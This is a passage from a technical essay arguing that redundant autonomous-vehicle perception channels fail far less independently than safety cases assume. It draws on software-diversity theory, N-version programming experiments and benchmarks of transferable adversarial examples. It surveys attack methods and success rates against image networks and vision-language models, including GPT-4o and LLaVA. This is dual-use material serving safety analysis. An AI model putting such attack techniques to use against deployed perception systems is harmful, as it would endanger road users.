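# Transferable adversarial examples and cross-sensor physical attacks as common causes of failure in redundant perception

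## Redundant perception and the claim of independent failure

An autonomous vehicle's perception system identifies what is on the road ahead. Its sensors, such as cameras and lidars (laser scanners), collect data that neural networks turn into a list of objects. Any single sensor or network will eventually miss something, so engineers use several to perceive the same scene. A channel is one complete path from a sensor or network to a perception result. A system with two or more channels for the same task is redundant.

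Much of the safety case for redundancy rests on multiplying the channels' failure probabilities. Suppose a camera channel and a lidar channel each miss an obstacle once in a thousand demands, a demand being an occasion on which there is an obstacle to detect. If the two fail independently, both miss the same obstacle once in a million demands (1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000). Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, give the same figures for a pair of programs, but warn that claims of independent failure are "hard to justify and rarely (if ever) correct". *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) uses hours of driving instead, calculating that two independent sensing systems that each run 10⁴ hours between failures would fail together once in 10⁸ hours.

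Multiplying the channels' failure rates is attractive because it greatly reduces the testing needed. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, derive the number of failure-free trials required. By their formulas, it takes about three million trials without a miss to show, with 95% confidence, that a system misses fewer than one obstacle in a million. Showing that each of two channels misses fewer than one in a thousand takes about 3,700 trials per channel. If the channels fail independently, this second test establishes the same one-in-a-million bound for the whole system.

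### What a camera and a lidar deliver

A camera records the light from a scene as a flat grid of pixels. A lidar sends out infrared laser pulses and times their echoes to produce a point cloud, a set of points in space that mark where the pulses struck something. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), by researchers at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, lists the camera's strengths as high resolution, texture and low price. The camera's weaknesses are that distance is hard to estimate from a flat image, and that low sun and bad weather degrade the image. A lidar measures distance directly. Many cars also carry radar, which measures distance and speed with radio waves and works well in fog and rain, but at a coarser resolution.

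A detection network turns camera or lidar data into a list of objects. For a camera, each entry has a box around the object, a class label such as "pedestrian", and a confidence score (Khan, Islam and Hasan, *SoK*, 2026). For a lidar, the box is three-dimensional. The software normally discards entries whose score falls below a threshold, so a channel can miss a pedestrian even though its network has drawn a box in the right place. An attacker who wants a miss only has to lower the score below that threshold.

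Fusion combines the output of several sensors. In late fusion, each sensor has its own detection network, and the system combines the finished detections. It may, for example, project the lidar's box into the camera image and treat the two boxes as one object if they overlap enough. In early or feature-level fusion, the system combines the data before detection, and a single network looks for objects in the combined data. The one-in-a-million figure comes from multiplying the miss rates of two detection channels. A car that relies on early fusion has two sensors but only one channel, with one miss rate, so the calculation does not apply to it.

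### Two ways to combine the channels

Under the simplest rule, the car reacts to an obstacle if either the camera channel or the lidar channel reports it. An attacker must then defeat both channels to hide an obstacle, but only one to make the car brake for a ghost, an obstacle that is not there. Ghosts can also be dangerous, because a car that brakes hard at speed may be hit by one close behind it.

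The other common rule is a majority vote of three channels, where an attacker must defeat two to cause either error. N-version programming uses the same rule: several teams write a program from one specification, and a voter picks the majority answer. *Reliability via N-version programming* (The Shape of Code, 2026) reports renewed interest in the technique now that language models write programs cheaply. The table compares the two rules, assuming that each channel misses one obstacle in a thousand, reports a ghost in one clear scene in a thousand, and fails independently of the others.

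| Rule | Channels to defeat to hide an obstacle | Chance of a miss | Channels to defeat to create a ghost | Chance of a ghost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either of two suffices | 2 | 1 in a million | 1 | about 2 in a thousand |
| Majority of three | 2 | about 3 in a million | 2 | about 3 in a million |

The third channel protects against ghost detections. An attacker who wants to hide an object still has to fool only two channels, and can now choose which two.

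The Mobileye researchers propose the majority vote, with three subsystems that separate teams engineer on different technologies. Their target is less than one safety-critical sensing mistake in 10⁹ hours, far beyond what anyone can check by driving. They do not assume perfect independence. They assume that for any two subsystems

P(both fail) ≤ c × P(first fails) × P(second fails),

where c is some constant, and c = 1 covers full independence. The vote misses a danger only if at least one of the three possible pairs misses it. If each subsystem misses with probability at most p, each pair does so with probability at most cp², and the vote with at most 3cp². The same holds for ghosts, which gives 6cp² for either mistake. With a small c, on the order of 10⁵ test examples per subsystem can then stand in for 10⁹.

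The argument depends on c being small, and the researchers give only qualitative reasons for that. Stray metal objects disrupt radar, they say, whereas bad weather disrupts cameras. They concede that fog, heavy rain and snow degrade both cameras and lidar, but argue that the two seldom make the same kind of mistake, because cameras tend to miss objects while lidar reports objects that aren't there. This reasoning is plausible, but it isn't a measurement of c.

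### Three meanings of "independent"

The failures of two channels are statistically independent if the failure of one does not change the failure probability of the other. Only then can the two probabilities be multiplied to get the probability that both fail. A blown headlamp bulb and a nail in the tyre are about as close to independent as failures get in everyday driving, because knowing about one doesn't help predict the other.

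A channel's failure region is the set of inputs on which it gives a dangerously wrong result. A camera network's failure region might include every scene with a darkly dressed pedestrian on an unlit road. Mistaking a van for a lorry is also an error, but usually not a dangerous one. The joint failure region is the set of inputs that lie in the failure regions of enough channels to make the system fail. If a car needs only one of its camera and lidar channels to detect a pedestrian, and the lidar channel misses people in heavy spray, then the joint failure region includes scenes with a darkly dressed pedestrian in heavy spray on an unlit road.

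The one-in-a-million figure is a claim about how often the two channels fail on the same demand. If each channel fails once in a thousand demands, knowing these rates only narrows the probability of a joint failure to between zero, if the channels have no failures in common, and one in a thousand, if they share all of them. Independence is not the best case, since an ideal pair, as Littlewood and Strigini point out, would never fail on the same input.

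Engineers also call channels independent when separate teams have developed them, or when the hardware is physically separate, with its own mounting, wiring and power supply. Littlewood and Strigini complain that the early literature on fault-tolerant software ran such meanings together, with "independent" teams building "independent" versions that would then fail "independently". Of these, only independent failure has a formal definition. The road-vehicle safety standard ISO 26262 (ISO, *Road vehicles*, 2018) requires "sufficient independence" of the elements that share a safety requirement, and also applies the term to the people who assess the result.

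Components developed separately can still have correlated failures. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson tested programs that different people had written to do the same job. The programs were individually very reliable, but more than one failed on the same test substantially more often than independence predicts. Gottschalk and colleagues found that the errors of neural-network image classifiers had a correlation close to 0.60, rather than the zero expected under independence, even when the classifiers had separate training data, architectures and training.

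An invented example shows how this can happen even when neither channel influences the other. Suppose one demand in a hundred is hard, such as a pedestrian in thick fog. Each channel misses one hard demand in ten and never misses any other, so it misses one obstacle in a thousand overall, as in the opening example. If the channels' misses are independent of each other on hard demands, both miss one hard demand in a hundred, or one demand in ten thousand overall. This is a hundred times the rate obtained by multiplying the two channels' overall miss rates. The correlation arises even if separate teams built the channels, because both channels observe the same road.

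Physical separation also doesn't help with a condition that reaches both places, such as fog in front of both the windscreen camera and the roof lidar. Littlewood and Strigini discuss a larger case, the thirteen root servers of the internet's domain name system. The servers are far apart, so a fire at one site doesn't affect the others. But if they all ran software with the same hidden defect, an attacker who found it could break into every server with little more effort than the first one took.

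A common cause is a single event or condition that makes two or more channels fail together. Fog and the shared defect are both common causes, and so is a lorry that throws mud over both camera and lidar. ISO 26262, as worded in Ansys' *ISO 26262 Definitions*, defines failures as dependent when the probability that they occur together is not the product of their separate probabilities. Reliability engineers often allow for common causes with a beta factor, the fraction of a component's failure rate attributed to those causes.

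Testing on about 30,000 demands would probably expose an overlap as large as the one in the fog example. But showing that both channels miss together less than once in a million demands takes roughly three million, and the multiplication was meant to make that much testing unnecessary. For software in general, Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify the assumption of independent failure at the extreme reliabilities life-critical systems need, and that the subjective arguments for it are too weak to make it an axiom.

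### From diversity to protection against attack

An adversarial example is an input altered on purpose to make a model get it wrong, such as a stop sign with stickers on it that the camera network no longer recognises. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's internals, as a former employee with a copy of the network would. In a black-box attack, the attacker does not know them and must learn about the model from outside, perhaps by watching when the car brakes. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses the same division in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning.

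The feasible set contains the inputs that a given attacker can bring about in the physical world. For example, an attacker with a van can leave an object at the roadside or put stickers on a sign, but cannot create fog or change individual pixels inside a passing car. An attack on the whole system succeeds when the attacker finds an input that lies in both the feasible set and the joint failure region, even if that input is rare in ordinary traffic. Researchers have looked for such inputs, and Khan and colleagues cite objects that interfere with camera, lidar and radar at the same time.

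Littlewood and Strigini argue that probability applies even to deliberate attacks. Because the attacker is unsure about the system and the owner is unsure about the attacker, the owner still experiences new intrusions as a random process. They also describe a case in which redundancy works as hoped, where an attacker who has to guess a separate, well-chosen password for each of N servers needs N times the effort.

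Diversity, in the sense of deliberate difference between channels, is supposed to put the attacker of a vehicle in the same position. Vyas and Xu (2024), in *Key Safety Design Overview in AI-driven Autonomous Vehicles*, give the usual engineering version, that different components or algorithms make common-cause failures less likely, with camera, radar and lidar as their example. In computer security, Littlewood and Strigini found the matching hope that diverse subsystems, each with unknown weaknesses, will not fall to the same attack. With every step written out, the argument runs:

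1. The channels are diverse: they use different sensors, networks, training data or development teams.
2. Diverse channels have different weaknesses, so on ordinary inputs their failures are statistically independent, or nearly so.
3. An input that an attacker has altered to defeat one channel is, for the other channels, no more dangerous than an ordinary input.
4. An attacker who wants to defeat several channels must therefore solve a separate problem for each, and cannot solve them all with one computation.
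5. Even if the joint failure region contains some inputs, the attacker cannot bring them about on a real road, because no practicable object or change to the scene misleads sensors of different kinds at once.
6. The fusion step adds no weakness of its own: the combined result is dangerously wrong only when enough single channels are.
7. Therefore the chance that an attack defeats the whole system is close to the product of its chances against the channels it must defeat.

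## Ordinary inputs that separately built channels get wrong together

Step 2 of the argument is that diverse channels fail independently, or nearly so, on ordinary inputs. Researchers can check this without an attacker by counting how often separately built systems fail on the same input. The theory and the first large experiment come from software engineering in the 1980s, and the work on image networks is more recent.

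### Why difficult inputs make failures coincide

The fog example in the previous section is a special case of a general result. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) treats writing a program as a random draw from the many programs that one specification can lead to, depending on who writes them and what mistakes they make. Training a neural network can be treated the same way, since two runs with different random starting values produce different networks.

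Let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen channel from the development process fails on input x. Salako and Strigini (2013), in *When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures?*, call θ the difficulty function. If θ(x) = 0.2, a fifth of the channels the process could produce would fail on x.

Now suppose that two teams follow the same process in complete isolation. On a particular input x, each team's channel fails with probability θ(x), and one team's luck has no bearing on the other's, so both channels fail with probability θ(x)². On any single input, then, the failures are independent. But a car meets many different inputs, and the overall probability of a joint failure is the average of θ(x)² over all of them, weighted by how often each occurs. With E for this average:

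P(one given channel fails) = E[θ]

P(both fail) = E[θ²]

The variance of a quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average, so Var(θ) = E[θ²] − (E[θ])². Rearranging gives

P(both fail) = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term is the product of the two failure probabilities, which an engineer who assumes independence would use as the probability of joint failure. The second term is never negative and is zero only if every input is equally difficult. Any variation in difficulty therefore makes the probability of joint failure higher than the product, even if the teams never communicated. Eckhardt and Lee thought constant difficulty was unlikely in most applications.

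In an invented example, nine demands in ten are easy, and each channel misses the obstacle on 1% of them. The rest are hard, and each channel misses the obstacle on 21% of them. Overall, each channel misses 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 21% = 3% of obstacles. Multiplying the two channels' miss rates gives a joint miss rate of 0.09%. The actual joint rate is 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.21² = 0.0045, or 0.45%, which is five times as high. The difference of 0.0036 is the variance of θ.

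With the same numbers, if the first channel has missed an obstacle, there is a 70% chance that the demand was hard, so the second channel's chance of missing it rises from 3% to 15%. Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, applies the same reasoning to hardware. If one of two emergency cooling pumps fails to start, the conditions are probably hard on pumps of that type, so the other pump is more likely to fail too.

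The factor of five corresponds to the constant c in the Mobileye researchers' inequality, which has to be small for their testing argument to work. In this model c = 1 + Var(θ)/(E[θ])², and better engineering can make it larger. If the teams eliminate every miss on easy demands but make no progress on the hard ones, each channel's miss rate falls from 3% to 2.1%, the joint miss rate falls only from 0.45% to 0.441%, and c rises from five to ten. Independence depends on how evenly the failures are spread across inputs, so a low failure rate is no sign of it, as Eckhardt and Lee point out.

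They also calculated how this affects majority voting. In one hypothetical population, the average program failed on 2 inputs in 10,000, with the failures concentrated on about 1% of inputs. A vote among five programs cut the failure rate by a factor of about 100, but would have cut it by a factor of more than 100,000 if the programs failed independently. Getting the rate below one in a billion took seventeen programs; with independent failures, five would have been enough. On inputs that more than half of the population gets wrong, adding voters makes failure more likely. If θ(x) = 0.6, a single program fails with probability 60%, and a majority of three with probability about 65%.

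All of this concerns averages over the pairs that a process could produce, and a particular pair may do much better. But a manufacturer that wants to claim that the pair in its cars does better needs evidence about that pair, and the fact that the teams worked separately is not such evidence.

### Channels that find different inputs difficult

Eckhardt and Lee's two teams followed the same process. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let the processes differ, as they do when a project manager prescribes different methods to each team. Each process then has its own difficulty function, θ_A and θ_B, and

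P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for one process tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for the other. When it is negative, the pair does better than independent channels would. The table gives an invented example for a camera and a lidar channel.

| Demand | Share of demands | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss |
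|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear daylight | 80% | 1% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Unlit road at night | 10% | 21% | 1% | 0.21% |
| Heavy spray by day | 10% | 1% | 21% | 0.21% |
| All demands | 100% | 3% | 3% | 0.05% |

Each channel misses as often as in the first example, but both miss together on only 0.05% of demands, compared with 0.09% for independent channels and 0.45% for two channels from one process. This is the strongest theoretical argument for combining different sensors. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) calls this practice functional diversity and gives the example of aircraft instruments that measure speed or altitude by different physical principles.

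This advantage is easy to lose, however. Suppose thick fog replaces clear daylight in 1% of all demands, and each channel misses half of all obstacles in the fog. The joint miss rate rises to about 0.3%, roughly 2.5 times the product of the two channels' new miss rates. A rare condition that impairs both channels can outweigh two common conditions that each impair only one.

Using different methods does guarantee that a mixed pair's joint failure probability is at most the average of those for two A channels and two B channels, since (θ_A − θ_B)² cannot be negative. So a manufacturer choosing between two equally good processes loses nothing, on average, by using one of each. That is a reason to build diverse channels, but it doesn't justify multiplying their failure rates. The sign of the covariance has to be measured, because the theory doesn't determine it.

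Both models also assume that the teams are perfectly isolated, which is rarely true. Salako and Strigini extend the models to developments with common influences, such as a clarification of the specification sent to every team or a shared set of test cases. These influences may make failures correlated even on a single input. For example, if two perception teams buy their image labels from the same contractor, a bad batch could make both networks worse at recognising cyclists. Common influences can also help, because correcting an error in the specification improves every channel. Littlewood and colleagues report that Boeing decided against diverse software for its 777 because keeping teams apart would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, which helps protect against errors in the requirements.

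### Programs by students and by coding agents

Knight and Leveson's experiment, published in 1986, was the first designed to test whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program from the same specification without discussing it. The programs had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Knight and Leveson accepted each program only after it passed 200 random tests, then ran it on a million more. They counted a failure whenever any of the program's 241 outputs differed from those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

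Six of the programs never failed, and twenty-three were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If the programs had failed independently, about 126 such tests would be expected (the figure implied by the published test statistic). On two tests, eight of the twenty-seven programs failed. Their independence model gave each program the same chance of failure on every test, so in Eckhardt and Lee's terms, the experiment rejected the assumption that all tests were equally difficult.

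The students' mistakes suggest why their programs failed on the same inputs. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. More than one student checked whether three points lie on a line but forgot one of the two ways they can. About half of the faults involved two or more programs, and these shared faults occurred at both universities. The student with the most experience of real-time systems made several of the same mistakes as the others.

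Knight and Leveson cautioned that this result covered only one small application. They concluded that multi-version programming may be less reliable than the independence calculation predicts, but not that it is useless.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems in place of the students. They gave the original specification to 69 combinations of coding agent, language model and programming language, covering five agent systems, 23 models and three languages. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests and went on to a million further tests. Twenty-seven of these programs never failed. On 429 tests, at least two programs failed together, compared with the 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

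That ratio of 3.7 is smaller than the tenfold excess of 1986, but it understates the overlap. One poor program failed on 10,469 tests, and its chance overlaps with the others account for roughly three quarters of the 115 joint failures expected by chance. Among the 17 programs written in Rust, about 5 joint failures would be expected if the programs failed independently, but there were 419. Using different languages did little to help. Of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both programs failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same tests.

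Most of the shared failures came from one geometric test in the specification, which checks whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs computed the circle that passes through all three points, which is sometimes larger than the smallest circle that contains them. Agents from different makers, writing in different languages, made this same mistake.

Ron and colleagues nevertheless regard their results as strong evidence in favour of redundancy. They formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and found that majority voting cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and that 11,844 groups never failed. Both figures overstate the benefit of voting. Without the one poor program, the remaining 47 average about 173 failures each, so much of the gain comes from outvoting it. And 10,296 of the groups contain at least two flawless programs, so they cannot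 fail whatever the third one does. The other 7,000 groups, in which at least two programs have faults, are a better test of diversity. Only 1,548 of these never failed, whereas most would have if failures were independent. Voting is useful here mainly because it protects against picking a bad program.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for a wider range of tasks. Twelve language models solved 224 programming problems, and voting among five solutions raised the share of fully correct answers from 0.88 to 0.91, which is 44% of the gain that independence would have allowed. When all the solutions in a group came from one model, voting achieved less than 30% of the possible gain. Mixing models therefore helped, as Littlewood and Miller's theory suggests, but the failures were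 still far from independent.

Such comparisons treat every test as equally hard, which may be unfair because hard tests can make programs fail together without any deeper similarity between them. Nogueira and colleagues therefore analyse ordinary tests and edge cases separately. The distinction matters when investigating why programs fail, but not when calculating how often a redundant system fails, since the system meets both hard and easy cases in operation.

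### Photographs that many networks get wrong

Designers of image networks have fewer ways to make their systems differ than programmers do. Many networks learn from the same public photograph collections, especially ImageNet, whose standard version sorts over a million pictures into 1,000 categories. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019), Mania, Miller and colleagues compared the predictions of networks proposed for ImageNet over the years. The networks' predictions matched far more often than their accuracy alone would explain.

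Raw agreement is a poor measure for this purpose, because two accurate networks agree on most images simply by being right. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, used a measure called error consistency, which corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

Here, two networks agree on an image when both are right or both are wrong. Suppose each is wrong on 10% of images. If their errors are independent, both are right on 81% and both are wrong on 1%, so they agree on 82%. If both are instead wrong on 6%, then both are right on 86%, they agree on 92%, and κ = 0.10/0.18, or about 0.56. A κ of zero means their errors overlap no more than chance would produce, and a κ of one means they fail on exactly the same images.

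Geirhos and colleagues found that convolutional networks, the standard type at the time, made errors that were highly consistent with one another's whatever their architecture, but barely more consistent with human errors than chance. The test images included silhouettes and outlines, so the numbers don't apply to road scenes. Still, the comparison suggests that designing a new architecture is a weak way to get different errors.

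For two networks of equal accuracy, κ equals the correlation between their errors, so it can be compared directly with the correlation of about 0.60 that Gottschalk and colleagues measured. If two channels each miss with probability p and their misses have correlation ρ, both miss with probability p² + ρp(1 − p). With p at one in a thousand and ρ at 0.60, that is about six in ten thousand. The second channel would then prevent only 40% of the first one's misses, instead of the 99.9% it would prevent if the misses were independent. It is an open question whether the correlation stays this high when errors are so rare.

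The most striking shared errors occur on ImageNet-A, a collection of 7,500 photographs. To build it, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, gathered photographs of 200 ImageNet categories from websites such as Flickr and iNaturalist. They removed every picture that ResNet-50, a widely used network, classified correctly, and checked the rest by hand. DenseNet-121, which has a different architecture, classified only about 2% of the final collection correctly. Despite the paper's title, these photographs are not adversarial examples in the sense used here, because nobody altered them to cause an error.

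Later networks have far surpassed that score. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned images from the internet. On ordinary ImageNet pictures, CLIP matched an older network, ResNet-101, at 76% correct. On ImageNet-A, ResNet-101 scored under 3% and CLIP scored 77%. By 2025, the largest model in *Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues) was getting more than 90% right. Most of these photographs were therefore too hard only for one generation of camera networks.

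This progress doesn't show whether today's networks fail independently. A high score on ImageNet-A means that a model correctly classifies most of the images that ResNet-50 got wrong. Two models that each score 90% could share all of their remaining errors or none of them, and their scores would be the same either way.

The pictures in ImageNet-A were selected because ResNet-50 misclassified them, so ResNet-50's score on the collection is uninformative. The selection didn't guarantee that other networks would fail. Selecting by one network's errors reveals any correlation with another network's errors, but doesn't create it. In the easy-and-hard example above, the second channel misses 15% of the demands that the first channel missed, compared with 3% of demands in general. If every demand were equally difficult, it would miss 3% of both.

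Because the photographs were selected for ResNet-50's errors, DenseNet-121's 98% error rate estimates only how often it fails given that ResNet-50 has failed. Calculating the rate of joint failure requires ResNet-50's own failure rate, which the collection doesn't provide. The candidate photographs may also have been harder than ordinary ImageNet pictures before selection, in which case part of DenseNet-121's poor score reflects their source rather than overlap between the two networks' weaknesses. The procedure is hardest on networks that resemble ResNet-50. A fair test of two current models would start with fresh photographs and collect the errors of each in turn. For driving, it would count only dangerous errors, not harmless ones such as confusing two species of mushroom.

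### Faulty labels, shared training data or hard scenes

How a manufacturer should address shared errors depends on their cause. Some come from faulty test labels rather than from the networks. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, estimated that at least 6% of the labels in ImageNet's validation set are wrong. If a picture of a fox is labeled "wolf", two networks that answer "fox" are both marked wrong, so two perfect networks would appear to fail on exactly the same images. To the extent that faulty test labels are the cause, measured correlations are too high and the remedy is to correct the labels. Such labels can't be the main explanation for ImageNet-A, whose makers checked the pictures by hand, or for the launch-interceptor programs, whose shared mistakes researchers traced to particular lines of code.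 Faulty labels in the training data can cause real shared errors, because two networks can both learn the mistake and repeat it on the road.

Shared training data would be an easier cause to address than hard scenes, because a manufacturer can change the data. Networks that have learned from the same pictures may rely on the same shortcuts, such as recognising a cow by the grass around it, or on the subtler patterns known as non-robust features. CLIP's result supports this explanation, since it did no better than the older network on ordinary pictures but much better on ImageNet-A. However, CLIP also differed in architecture and training method, which may also explain the result. And the networks that Gottschalk and colleagues tested made correlated errors despite their separate training data. Separate collections of similar pictures can have the same gaps. For example, if neither collection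 includes many overturned lorries, neither network will learn to recognise one.

In the remaining cases, the scene gives the camera too little information. A camera may record almost nothing of a pedestrian in dark clothes on an unlit road, and training can't recover what isn't in the image. A second camera network would then add little, and the car would need a different kind of sensor or a lower speed. The low consistency between networks and human observers suggests that many of the shared errors in those tests are not of this kind, because people often got the same images right. This is mildly encouraging for two camera networks, since better training might reduce the overlap in their errors. It also means that a human reviewer of recorded drives can't reliably spot the scenes in which both networks will fail, because many of them will look easy.

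## How far an attack on one network carries over to another

Two networks that fail on many of the same ordinary photographs may still react differently to a photograph altered to fool one of them. Step 3 of the argument assumes that an input altered to defeat one channel is no more dangerous to the other channels than an ordinary input. Researchers test this assumption by computing adversarial examples on one network, the surrogate model, and showing them to another, the target model. If the target gets an example wrong too, the attack has transferred. The attacker doesn't need access to the target, only a surrogate that resembles it closely enough, and anyone can download capable image networks for free.

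### What a transfer rate measures

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce the intended error, but studies differ on what they count as an attempt. Suppose a researcher alters 1,000 photographs to fool a surrogate and then shows them to a target. The target gets 200 of the photographs wrong both before and after alteration. Of the other 800, 400 fool the surrogate once altered, and 80 of those also fool the target. The remaining 400 fool neither network. On 8 of the 80, the target gives the specific wrong answer the researcher wanted.

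| What counts as an attempt | What counts as a success | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every altered photograph | Any wrong answer | 280 / 1,000 | 28% |
| Photographs the target gets right when unaltered | Any wrong answer | 80 / 800 | 10% |
| The same, if the altered version also fools the surrogate | Any wrong answer | 80 / 400 | 20% |
| Photographs the target gets right when unaltered | The attacker's chosen answer | 8 / 800 | 1% |

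All four rates describe the same experiment. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a review and benchmark of more than a hundred attack methods, uses the first definition. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses the second. A rate under the first definition is hard to interpret without the target's ordinary error rate, which is 20% here. Step 3 amounts to the claim that the two figures are about equal, so a study that reports only the 28% can't test it.

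An attack's reported success rate can be much higher than its actual effect. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on models that answer questions about pictures. For one of these models, OpenFlamingo, it lists a success rate of 98.2% on questions about text in photographs, but it also lists 90.0% for unaltered photographs. The paper defines success as turning a right answer into a wrong one, so the second figure should be zero, and the table seems to count every wrong answer instead. The attack added about eight percentage points to the errors of a model that could hardly do the task. For GPT-4o, a commercial model from OpenAI, the same table gives 2.2% without an attack and 32.0% with one on a simpler task, sorting pictures into ten categories. The attack therefore added about 30 points there, despite the lower success rate.

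An untargeted attack aims for any wrong answer, and a targeted attack for a particular one. The difference matters when channels vote. If three channels vote on what a road sign shows, and an attack makes two of them wrong in different ways, no answer has a majority and the car can at least detect the disagreement. To get a false answer accepted, the attacker needs two channels to make the same mistake. When the channels vote only on whether an obstacle is ahead, there is just one wrong answer, so the two kinds of attack are the same.

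Transfer rates also depend on how much the attacker may change the image. Digital images usually store the red, green and blue of each pixel as numbers from 0 to 255, and most studies let an attack change each number by at most 8 or 16. These limits keep the changes hard to see, but they have little relevance to a sticker on a road sign, which can change part of the image drastically.

Finally, each transfer rate is measured on a particular pair of models. The two may share training images, an architecture, or a task, and a rate measured on very similar models is a poor guide to the rate for a pair with little in common.

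### From the first experiments to the 2026 benchmark

Researchers have known about transfer since they began studying adversarial examples in deep networks. In 2014, Szegedy and colleagues reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that an alteration computed for one network could also fool another trained on a different part of the data. In 2016, Papernot and colleagues showed in *Transferability in Machine Learning* that attacks also carry over between different kinds of model, such as neural networks and decision trees. They used this to attack classifiers of handwritten digits hosted by Amazon and Google, training a surrogate model with 800 queries. The resulting adversarial examples fooled Amazon's classifier about 96% of the time and Google's about 89% of the time.

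Handwritten digits are an easy case, with ten categories and little variety. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2017), Liu and colleagues studied networks trained on ImageNet. They found that untargeted attacks transferred readily, but targeted attacks computed with existing methods almost never produced the chosen answer on another network. They had more success when they computed the attack on several surrogates at once, an approach covered in a later section.

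The benchmark by Wang and colleagues shows how far this has changed. They altered 1,000 ImageNet-style pictures, changing each colour value by at most 16, and used ResNet-50 as the surrogate in most tests. The targets included three other convolutional networks and four vision transformers, a newer architecture that divides a picture into patches and learns how they relate. They also tested five defences, including a network trained on adversarial examples. The table gives the results of six methods on four of the networks, as percentages of all altered pictures.

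| Method | Intended error | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | VGG-16 (convolutional) | ViT (transformer) | Network trained on adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM, the basic step-by-step attack | Any | 99.6 | 36.5 | 7.5 | 39.7 |
| MI-FGSM, which adds momentum | Any | 99.9 | 57.9 | 14.5 | 40.6 |
| MEF | Any | 99.3 | 95.3 | 68.4 | 47.6 |
| OPS | Any | 99.8 | 98.8 | 90.6 | 60.9 |
| SU | Chosen | 100.0 | 6.2 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
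| L2T | Chosen | 100.0 | 80.5 | 41.5 | 0.2 |

All six methods succeed almost every time on the surrogate, so success there doesn't indicate how well an attack will transfer. The basic attack fits the surrogate so closely that it rarely works on a transformer, but OPS, the best untargeted method, fools the same transformer on nine pictures in ten. Targeted transfer is no longer rare either. L2T produced the chosen answer on 41.5% of pictures against the transformer, although it was designed for untargeted attacks.

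The benchmark sorts the methods into six families. Gradient-based methods, such as MI-FGSM and MEF, make the search for an alteration more stable, for example by averaging over slightly different versions of the picture. Input transformations resize, shift, mask or mix the picture during the search, so that the result depends less on exact details. The other four families disturb the surrogate's internal features instead of its final output, train a separate network to generate alterations, modify the surrogate itself, or combine several surrogates. Input transformations often did better than gradient-based methods, and they include OPS, the most successful method overall. Modifying the surrogate also worked well. Alterations made with DRA, which retrains ResNet-50 before attacking it, fooled the transformer on 75.3% of pictures.

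The last column of the table probably overstates how well the attacks work against the network trained to resist them. Even the basic attack scores almost 40% against this network, far more than against the undefended transformer, most likely because the network gets nearly 40% of the pictures wrong without any attack. The benchmark doesn't list error rates for unaltered pictures, which would settle the question, but the results for targeted attacks support this explanation. Ordinary errors seldom match the attacker's chosen answer, and no targeted method except OPS, which reached 45%, scored above 0.3% against this network. If the ordinary error rate is about 40%, MEF's 47.6% means it fooled the network on only about 13% of the pictures the network would otherwise classify correctly.

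Wang and colleagues also found that unequal comparisons had made some newer methods look better than they were. Under the same settings, several gradient-based methods did worse than VMI-FGSM, an older method they should have improved on. VMI-FGSM averaged 52.7% across all the networks, while two of its successors, AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM, averaged 36.3% and 39.9%. Some researchers had left strong older methods out of their comparisons, and some had compared an input transformation only with gradient-based attacks. Others had tested alterations in a numerical precision that an ordinary image file can't store, a problem that can be avoided by saving the picture as a file before testing it. These flaws don't mean that transfer is weak, since the best rates come from the benchmark's own equal tests. But a published claim of improvement is unreliable until someone else has rerun the method.

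Newer work also compares attacks under unequal limits. Zhang and colleagues let rival attacks change each pixel by at most 8, but they limit only the average change to 8 for their own method, so it can change the important parts of the picture more. Against LLaVA, an open model, their method succeeded 55.4% of the time, compared with 46.0% for the best rival. Under the same per-pixel limit as the rivals, it succeeded 48.8% of the time, so about two thirds of its lead came from being able to change some pixels more than others. They report that their altered pictures look about as close to the originals as those of the rival methods.

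### From open encoders to commercial models

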